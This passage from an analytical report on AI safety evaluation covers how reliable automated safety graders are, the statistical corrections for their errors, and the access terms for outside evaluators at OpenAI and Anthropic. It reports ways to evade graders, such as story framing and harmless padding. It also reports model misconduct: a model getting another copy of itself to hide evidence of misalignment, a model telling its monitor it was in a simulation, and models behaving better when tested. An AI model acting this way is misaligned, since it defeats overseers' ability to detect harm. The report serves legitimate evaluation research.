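The 11 graders agreed with human annotators only 62% to 71% of the time, perhaps partly because the annotators had studied a detailed rubric that the graders were not given. Graders that agreed more with humans were not reliably less biased. If most of the safe responses in a validation set begin with an apology, a grader that only looks for apologies will seem accurate. These graders are now old, and newer ones may be less influenced by apologies. Developers can still run the same tests on current graders at little cost.

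Eiras and colleagues' test of style also gives error rates. They had a model rewrite the 100 responses as stories. A human annotator who had not seen the original labels confirmed that all the verdicts should stay the same.

| Grader | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, as stories | Specificity, original | Specificity, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's own grader | 88% | 64% | 78% | 86% |
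| ShieldGemma | 50% | 30% | 90% | 96% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 96% | 98% | 88% | 82% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 88% | 94% |

Three of the four graders missed more harm in responses written as stories. If a developer's new model writes in a more literary style than the last one, the developer could therefore report a safety improvement that comes only from grading errors. When Eiras and colleagues surrounded the harmful content with harmless text, WildGuard, the most accurate grader on the original responses, missed all 50 harmful responses.

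Layout can also affect graders' verdicts. Dev and colleagues found that, on ten HarmBench items, graders gave the expected verdict an average of 50% to 62% of the time after blank lines, extra spaces or indentation were added. But they gave it only 68% of the time when nothing had changed, so layout can explain only part of the errors.

A grader's preference for its own model family is harder to measure, because models from that family may deserve the high scores it gives them. Researchers need an outside standard, such as human ratings of the same responses, or graders from several companies. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, had six graders from five companies score 12 AI systems on German legal problems. The other graders ranked the systems in almost the same order as the main grader, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97, so any family preference was too small to change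 the ranking much. But the systems differed widely in ability, and a mild preference could still decide a comparison between two systems of similar ability.

### Grading what models write

Researchers often validate a grader on human-written text, then use it on text from models. Nagl and colleagues found a large difference between the two. They selected 45 answers to exam-style legal cases: 15 by people working alone, 15 by people with AI help and 15 by AI systems. Five legal reviewers marked the answers, with three reviewers per answer, without knowing who or what had written them.

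The researchers then applied a replacement test. For each reviewer, they checked whether the automated grader's marks were about as close to the other reviewers' marks as that reviewer's own were. A grader passes if it matches or beats at least half of the reviewers. The main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, matched or beat three of the five reviewers on the human-written answers but none on the model-written answers. The other five graders' success rates also dropped on the model-written answers.

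Nagl and colleagues did not test the cause, but graders may rely partly on polish. A student who writes a fluent legal argument in the right form usually understands the law, but an AI system can do this without understanding it. Many answers from the weaker AI systems were well organised but argued from the wrong legal rules. The grader marked such answers down, so polish cannot be the whole explanation. Graders also differed from the reviewers when an answer used different reasoning from the model solution to reach its conclusion, which may happen more often with AI systems than with students.

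Another possible explanation is that the AI answers were more alike in quality than the students' answers, so small marking errors would more easily put them in the wrong order. The correlation between the grader's marks and the reviewers' fell only from 0.76 to 0.64, a milder decline than the replacement test suggests.

The size of the drop is very uncertain with only 15 model-written answers and five reviewers, and marking a law exam differs from judging whether a response is dangerous. But models write nearly all the text that a safety grader evaluates. A developer that validates its grader on human-written examples, or on text from an older model, has little evidence about how the grader will perform on a new model's responses.

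### Who controls the grader?

The developer usually chooses the grader, writes the prompt and sets the threshold. It has often trained the grader too, as Anthropic did for the ExploitGym hacking benchmark and for its own test of political even-handedness.

Developers have practical reasons for this. Sending transcripts to a competitor's model could reveal an unreleased product or dangerous information, and the competitor's filters might block them. But the practice also gives developers a good deal of discretion. Depending on how it worded the grader prompt, a developer could have reported that DeepSeek V3 gave harmful responses 13% or 37% of the time, and either figure would have been a real result. Even without intending to cheat, a team that keeps adjusting a prompt until the verdicts look reasonable may stop sooner when the score is good.

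A related grader may also share the tested model's mistakes. If both learned from similar data to treat a dangerous laboratory procedure as harmless, the model will explain it and the grader will pass the explanation. Using another company's grader helps less than one might expect, because different companies' models make more similar mistakes as they improve, and graders favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, as Goel and colleagues reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three graders, two of which had opposite position biases. The panel was less biased than most single graders, but apologies in the answers and the order of the answers still affected its judgments.

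A grader can also accept the tested model's account of events, as Anthropic's monitor did when Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Evaluators can check for this by regrading the same transcripts with the model's reasoning removed.

Automated graders may also fail to apply rubrics that outside evaluators write themselves. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 graders would follow unusual safety policies. Under one policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Another treated even neutral information on a sensitive subject as unsafe, so a request for self-harm support services would fail. To follow these policies on requests in four languages, the graders should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%. They were about as accurate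 with no policy as with a standard one.

The graders could apply the definitions, at least in part. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but asked for "class 1" and "class 2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts. Their training on what counts as safe seems to have outweighed the instructions. The policies were deliberately odd, and a grader would probably follow a more conventional one better. But a bank or government institute that writes a strict policy may unknowingly get verdicts based on the policy of the company that trained the grader. If those verdicts are wrong, the bank or institute can defend itself by producing a sound rubric, and the company by saying it never saw the test.

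Changes of grader also make responsibility harder to trace. The company that runs a rented model can update it without changing its name, and a developer can replace its own grader between system cards. Zhang's supplementary experiment suggests how much changing graders could affect results. GLM-5 gave an average harmful rate of 14.2%, compared with 7.9% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, though differences in their prompts explain some of the gap. An evaluator can detect such a change by keeping a fixed set of human-labeled transcripts and regrading them before each test. Downloading an open-weight grader avoids the problem, since nobody else can alter the copy.

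Even an unchanged grader's verdicts vary a little between runs. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated a test with the model's randomness setting at zero. The changes mostly cancelled out, and win rates moved by less than one point.

Finally, the tested model may recognise that it is being graded. If it behaves better during the test than in ordinary use, the grader's verdict can be correct for the transcript but still mislead people about the model. A model could also write to get a favourable verdict, for instance by adding the kind of harmless padding that defeated WildGuard. Eiras and colleagues added that padding themselves, so their experiment shows only that the padding works. Catching a model doing this requires somebody to compare the grader's verdicts with the transcripts, and often only the developer has both.

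### When people disagree as well

Comparison with human graders can make automated graders look worse than they are, because people disagree a great deal. In Nagl and colleagues' study, the highest and lowest human marks for the same answer were on average 24 points apart on a 100-point scale. An automated grader that differs from one reviewer by ten points may therefore be no worse than a second human reviewer. The study also cites an earlier experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. Only 42% of the marks fell within one point of the average for that exam.

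Safety researchers disagree about their own field too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to rate AI safety research proposals written by a Claude model. Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences between two proposals agreed an estimated 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores, and kept only confident preferences with a clear gap in scores. This left 92 pairs of proposals and raised the estimated agreement to 77%.

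On those 92 pairs, the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. If guessing gives 50%, that is a κ of about 0.2, compared with 0.54 for people. The margin of error is about ten points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. It reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. The 92 pairs were also the ones people were most likely to agree on. For the many proposals that Baig and colleagues filtered out, there was no stable human view to compare with a model's.

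Developers would like AI models to take on more safety research, including choosing what to study. A model with poor judgement could then shape the tests as well as the scores. These results give little reason to trust models with that choice yet, but they also suggest that a single human expert is a weak check.

The strongest argument for automated graders is that even imperfect ones can find cases in far more material than people could read. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. At one minute each, one person would need roughly 4,000 working years to read them all, and reading a small random sample could easily have missed four incidents.

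Automated graders also have an advantage for accountability, because an outsider who has the transcripts, the grader model and the exact prompt can repeat the grading and look for errors. Zhang published all 12 prompts so that others could do this. A contractor's grading can't be repeated exactly, since conditions such as fatigue can't be recreated. But a fault in a grader prompt can affect every transcript in the test in the same direction, while a careless contractor affects only one batch.

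One compromise is to let the grader decide the easy cases and send the rest to people. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each answer and accepted the result only if nearly all the runs agreed. With the strictest rule, accuracy on correct-or-incorrect grading rose from 77.4% to 81.1%, and people would have had to mark about 14% of the answers. With five categories, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%, and people would have had to mark 46%. Repeated runs only reveal where the grader is unsure, so mistakes it makes every time still get through. People would also still have many cases to review. Anthropic had 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review after its first scan, and 14% of those would be about 1.3 million.

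## How do errors along the chain combine in the final number?

Suppose a new model will give real help with a poisoning if someone asks in the right way. Red-teamers find that way with probability 0.6. If they do, the automated grader flags the response with probability 0.8. If the grader flags it, the developer's staff include the finding in the system card with probability 0.9. The probability that the card reports the problem is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432, so its readers will probably not learn of the problem even though each stage is more likely to succeed than to fail.

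Most of the loss happens at the start. The red-teamers miss the behaviour 40% of the time, the grader loses another 12 percentage points, and the staff lose about 5. A perfect grader would raise the final figure from 43% to only 54%, whereas perfect red-teaming would raise it to 72%.

### When multiplying is valid

Each probability has to be conditional on the stages before it. The 0.8 must be the grader's success rate on the responses that the red-teamers obtain, but a developer is more likely to have a rate from other responses, such as those it used to validate the grader.

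The difference matters if the same behaviours are both hard to provoke and hard to recognise. Suppose half the dangerous behaviours are blatant, with a 0.9 chance of being elicited and a 0.95 chance of being flagged. The other half are subtle, with chances of 0.3 and 0.65. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.8, but 77% of the blatant behaviours reach the card and only 18% of the subtle ones do. The overall figure of 47% is slightly higher than the simple product, and it hides how poorly the process handles subtle harm.

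The calculation also assumes that each finding has only one chance to be elicited, graded and reported. With three independent red teams, at least one would elicit the poisoning advice 94% of the time. If each instance were then graded and reported independently, the finding would reach readers 82% of the time. If the grader and the staff instead treated every instance alike, that would fall to 67%, because more red-teaming cannot correct an error the grader makes every time.

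### From the true rate to the observed rate

Many figures in system cards are rates, and false alarms affect those as well as misses. Let p be the true share of harmful responses in a test and q the share that the grader flags. Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The grader flags a share Se of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the harmless ones, so

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

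Rearranging this to find p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for automated graders.

Suppose the grader in the poisoning example has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 on responses from model A. The developer then tests model B, which writes in a more literary style. Several graders miss harm more often in stories, and this one's sensitivity falls to 0.50 on B's responses. The table gives the results for 10,000 responses from each model.

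| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 200 (2%) | 300 (3%) |
| Harmful responses flagged | 160 | 150 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 294 | 291 |
| Observed rate | 4.54% | 4.41% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 2.0% | 3.0% |

B gives harmful responses 50% more often than A, but its observed rate is lower. Both observed rates are too high because the grader's false alarms outnumber its misses, so a developer might think publishing them was cautious. Correcting B's observed rate with the grader's error rates for A gives (0.0441 − 0.03) / 0.77, or 1.8%. This correction makes the wrong ranking look more convincing, since B now appears to give harmful responses about 8% less often than A, compared with 3% before.

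Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme reversal in practice when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but it came out 12.7 points behind on one grader's raw verdicts. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The grader was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, so Se + Sp − 1 was close to zero there, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the calibration.

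### Who should recalibrate the grader, and when

A grader's error rates depend on the model whose responses it grades and on the set of requests, so the firm that supplied the grader could not have measured them for model B before B existed. Whoever publishes the comparison, usually the developer, should therefore have people label a random sample of each model's responses after the final version is available and before anyone relies on the score. An outside evaluator can do this only with access to the transcripts. The labeling should be repeated whenever the developer changes the grader, its prompt or the mix of requests.

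If a supplier accurately reports its grader's error rates on A, and the developer applies them to B without checking, the mistake is the developer's. Readers can spot this only if the card includes the source of the error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and stating whether the models shared a calibration set.

When harm is rare, estimating the grader's sensitivity precisely takes many human labels. A random sample of 1,000 responses from B would contain about 30 harmful ones. If the grader caught 15 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 33% to 67%. Reviewers could detect a problem with less labelling by counting the harmful responses among those the grader passed. In 1,000 passed responses from each, they would expect to find about 4 harmful ones from A and 16 from B, a large enough difference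 to show that A's calibration does not fit B.

Specificity needs to be measured even more carefully. At a true rate of 2%, there are 49 harmless responses for every harmful one, so an error of one percentage point in specificity distorts the observed rate as much as an error of 49 points in sensitivity. If the grader's specificity on A were 96% but the developer assumed 97%, the corrected rate would be 3.3% instead of 2%.

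Few calibration sets can measure specificity that precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, and estimated its specificity at 96.8% from 94 cases, of which the model got three wrong. One more mistake would have lowered the estimate by about a percentage point. The correction can also produce an impossible negative rate, which happens when the observed rate is below 1 − Sp. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates for that dataset were negative.

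### Why a second grader helps less than expected

A developer might add a second grader and count a response as harmful if either one flags it. If each misses 20% of harmful responses and their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

With ρ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%. The second grader catches less than half of the first grader's misses, though the developer might have expected it to catch four-fifths.

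Adding a second grader also adds false alarms. If each grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses, again with a correlation of 0.5, about 4.5% of harmless responses are flagged by at least one grader. For model A, the second grader would catch 16 more of the 200 harmful responses and add about 143 false alarms.

A correlation of 0.5 between graders' errors is realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two responses, and the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another. They calculate the effective number of independent graders as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Two graders with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.33 independent graders, and the ten open-weight graders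 in their main test, with an average correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5. The formula describes how precisely the panel measures an average, so it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. But in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine graders were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

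Shared errors also make error margins too small if analysts count every vote as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses from one part of a benchmark. When they pooled the ten graders' 1,000 votes for each draw, the difference between the responses was statistically significant in 79% of the draws. Treating each pair as one observation reduced this to 52%.

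A more varied set of graders can help. Adding five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent graders from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three most accurate graders was still more accurate than a vote of all eleven (93.3% against 91.5%), so the added independence did not make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy.

### What zero findings can establish

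If a test finds nothing in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the observed rate is the value of q for which (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n this is close to 3/n, so the limit for 300 runs is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

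That 1% limit applies to the rate that reaches the card. If only 43% of the cases a determined attacker could produce reach the card, the limit on the true rate is 1% / 0.432, or about 2.3%. The developer would need nearly 700 clean runs to bring it back to 1%. For model B, the grader flags only half of the harmful responses, so 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 27% of cases reach the card, and the limit after 300 clean runs is 3.7%.

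These limits assume that the 43% and 27% are exact. Replacing each probability in the chain with its own worst case would give a limit more pessimistic than a 95% limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes this problem with combining rule-of-three figures. The limits also assume that the runs are independent. If a contractor fills in one template 300 times, those runs may provide little more information than a single run.

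An unedited score of zero should arouse suspicion. A grader with 97% specificity would wrongly flag about nine of 300 harmless responses and has roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of flagging none. If the card reports no findings, people have probably reviewed the flags and dismissed them all, or something has kept the flags from being reported. Readers would benefit from knowing how many flags there were and who dismissed them.

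Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an automated check that left the grader's flags out of the final result. Their company's AI agent took orders for a Singapore coffee brand, and the check decided whether each conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The grader had often flagged such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and the check again failed none. The developers had programmed the check to respond only to crashes and a few fixed rules, not to the grader's scores. The probability that a flag would reach the final count was therefore effectively zero, and no correction formula can recover a defect rate from a check that never reports a failure. This is a small study of one product, but a similar fault could go unnoticed in any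 system whose owners take zero failures as good news.

Even an accurate test result with no failures is weak evidence about rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that fails once in 100 prompts with one that fails half as often. The safer model is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, it is only about 1.3 times as likely to do so, and the result hardly distinguishes the two models.

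Skilled red-teaming can provide stronger evidence. In another of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failure is then nine times as likely if the model is safe, so it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the one-in-1,000 case. But if a campaign succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence of safety, however high its success rate.

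### Correcting the grader with human labels

Current methods correct the grader's errors by combining a large set of responses that only the grader has scored with a small set that people have also labelled. They treat the human labels as correct, although people often disagree about what is harmful. They correct only the grader's errors, because nobody can label a response that the red-teamers never obtained.

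Suppose the developer has 10,000 graded responses from model A, and people label another 1,000 chosen at random. The table applies the formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, to this example.

| Method | Expected estimate | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader verdicts | 4.54% | ±0.4 |
| Human labels alone | 2.0% | ±0.9 |
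| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.0% | ±1.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.0% | ±1.2 |
| PPI++ | 2.0% | ±0.8 |

The grader's raw verdicts give an estimate with the narrowest margin of error, but the estimate is wrong. Although the Rogan–Gladen correction is right on average, the developer would get a better estimate here by ignoring the grader and counting the harmful responses among the 1,000 that people labelled.

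Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the grader's rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the grader's rate exceeds the human rate on the labelled responses and subtracts that difference from the grader's rate on the large set. For A, this gives 4.54% − 2.54% = 2%. The method assumes that the grader's average error is the same in both sets, which is true apart from chance if the labelled responses are a random sample of the model's own responses. Using A's difference for B would give 1.87%, still far from 3%.

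PPI++ starts from the human rate and uses the grader only to adjust it:

estimate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate on the large set − grader's rate on the labelled set)

The weight λ depends on how well the grader's verdicts track the human labels, and is about 0.32 for A. A useless grader would get a weight near zero, leaving the human rate unchanged. The 10,000 automated verdicts improve the estimate about as much as 320 extra human labels would. Even with 1,000 labels for each model, the margin of error on the difference between A and B would be about 1.2 points, which is larger than the true difference of one point, so the developer could easily fail to show that B is worse.

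Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's choices between chatbot responses, using two graders and roughly 40 to 50 human labels for each comparison. They aimed for intervals that contain the true rate 90% of the time. PPI++ came close to that target, and its intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true rate but were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless. In some comparisons, intervals from the graders' raw verdicts never contained the true rate.

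The possible savings are limited. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) argue in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an automated grader can help no more than doubling the human data would, and they found even smaller savings in experiments. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) explains that this limit applies when the grader is only as accurate as the model it grades, which is common when a developer tests its best model.

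Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, because developers often label a calibration set in advance and reuse it. If the share of harmful responses differs between that set and the new test, PPI gives a biased estimate, but the Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. In their simulations, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. But on a set of chatbot comparisons, none of the seven graders they tried was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one made directly from the same number of human labels.

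The better choice depends on which assumption is more likely to hold. As B shows, the assumption of constant sensitivity is doubtful for a new model with a new style. A fresh random sample of the model's responses removes the main objection to PPI, so PPI++ seems the better default for a release decision.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents constrained maximum likelihood, a method for cases with few human labels. It finds the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make all the human and automated labels most probable, considering only error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. If the grader had caught 15 of 30 harmful responses from B, the method would limit its estimate of the grader's sensitivity to between roughly 40% and 60%.

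The limits make the estimate more stable but add some bias. If they exclude the true error rates, for instance because the labels came from another model, collecting more automated verdicts will not remove the bias. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, about as much as 10% more human labels would. Applying it separately to the grader's more and less confident verdicts reduced the error by up to about 30%. The tested models were small or old, including Alpaca-7B, so the gains may differ for current models.

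A developer may only need to know whether the harmful rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test that keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a model below a chosen level, such as 5%. Suppose the limit is 3%. With A's error rates, a true rate of 3% would produce an observed rate of 5.31%, so a lower observed rate is evidence that the true rate is below the limit. The test also allows for the uncertainty from 10,000 automated verdicts and 1,000 human labels, so it would certify a model only if its observed rate were below about 4.27%. Model A, with an observed rate of 4.54%, would fail even though its true rate is 2%.

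If the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be about 4.94% and A would pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate those rates the "oracle gap", and found it in every practical method they tested. If the developer tried to close the gap by treating the grader's error rates for A as exact and applying them to later models, model B, at 4.41%, would also pass, although its true rate is not below 3%.

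## What may an outside evaluator see and say?

The agreement between an outside evaluator and a developer determines what the evaluator can see, including whether it can see the transcripts it would need to recalibrate a grader. It also sets how long the evaluator has, who pays, which staff may take part and what the developer can remove before publication. These terms shape the findings before the public reads them.

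Early agreements let the developer decide nearly everything about what an evaluator could see and say. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude, but in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it said it had not audited either model. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and without enough access for a proper evaluation. There was also no formal expectation that its results would inform a release decision.

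### The right to block a conclusion

METR got more when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. It also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

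In return, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR and OpenAI informally understood that this review would check for confidential material and leave conclusions about safety alone. METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result. It was free to publish anything that rested only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

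That right may have covered METR's main conclusion, that the model could not fully automate AI research, because METR had relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. If those scores were not yet public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion. METR had only an informal understanding to protect it, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have honoured that understanding if the findings had been alarming.

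METR's statement that it changed nothing is easy to believe, since METR volunteered the weakness of its own position. But a right to block reports also affects the ones nobody sees. Suppose developers receive ten confidential assessments, three unfavourable, and block two of those three. The public sees eight reports, seven favourable, and all eight evaluators can truthfully say that the developer did not change their conclusions.

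METR still considers the arrangement "an excellent step forward", because evaluators and developers can try out methods without first negotiating a formal oversight relationship.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had a more generous agreement for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It kept a team inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's work on a single question. The team interviewed employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. By comparison, METR had access to Fable 5.1 for ten business days.

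Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

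Readers get a good deal of information about uncertainty. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. But readers cannot weigh most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different view.

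The access also let METR compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it published. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

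In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the same redaction rights over this review but did not use them to remove the disagreement, which is some evidence that a developer with broad rights can exercise them narrowly.

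### Four pilots at OpenAI

Much of the argument for embedding evaluators concerns timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and an evaluator who has only a login cannot examine those procedures.

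On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its access in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They will see selected tests, many old transcripts and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

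Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish any results on internal-only models. If it found that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but miss deception in an internal one, the public report could include only the result for released models. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there directly. The committee is therefore the only outside check on what OpenAI's managers do with the results for internal models.

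Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months. Apollo wants to know whether training encourages models to subvert their developers, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice it. Apollo and OpenAI had already worked together on training meant to prevent scheming. That experience should help Apollo ask good questions, but Apollo will also be assessing a training process whose safeguards it helped to test.

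*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Apollo's published conditions alongside those of the other assessors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR can set its own priorities, but only within the run that OpenAI has selected. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Under the Frontier Model Forum's classification, it seems closer to supplementation than to an independent check.

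| Arrangement | Time and access | What the developer can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions of the model, raw reasoning, questionnaire answers and some incidents | Conclusions about risk that depend on non-public information | METR published a note on OpenAI's legal rights |
| METR at Anthropic | About 11 weeks; interviews and internal data | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
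| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and old transcripts | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Requests that OpenAI refused, and restrictions that affected conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; the scope is in dispute | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by employees | How redactions and refusals to confirm statements affect conclusions |

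The right-hand column probably shows the biggest improvement on METR's early work. If an evaluator can describe its restrictions, readers can discount the result accordingly, even when the evaluator can't show them the evidence.

### Money and the next invitation

Most of this work involves no fee. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant number of free tokens from the companies. For the eleven-week assessment, Anthropic supplied tokens that METR used mostly to analyse data. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and desks.

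An evaluator that takes no fee has less to lose by reporting bad news, but it still needs the developer to give it access again. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI is deciding what Transluce may see next. A non-profit that exists to study frontier models may value that access more than a fee. Transluce might still get the second assessment after a harsh report, and its right to publish refusals gives it some protection, but it is under pressure to soften the report even if nobody at OpenAI mentions it.

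Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He takes the refusal as a point in favour of Goodfire's motives. The episode also shows that an assessor can have a great deal at stake in its relationship with a developer without being paid for the assessment.

### Altman's promise and the actual access

On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at his company too. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

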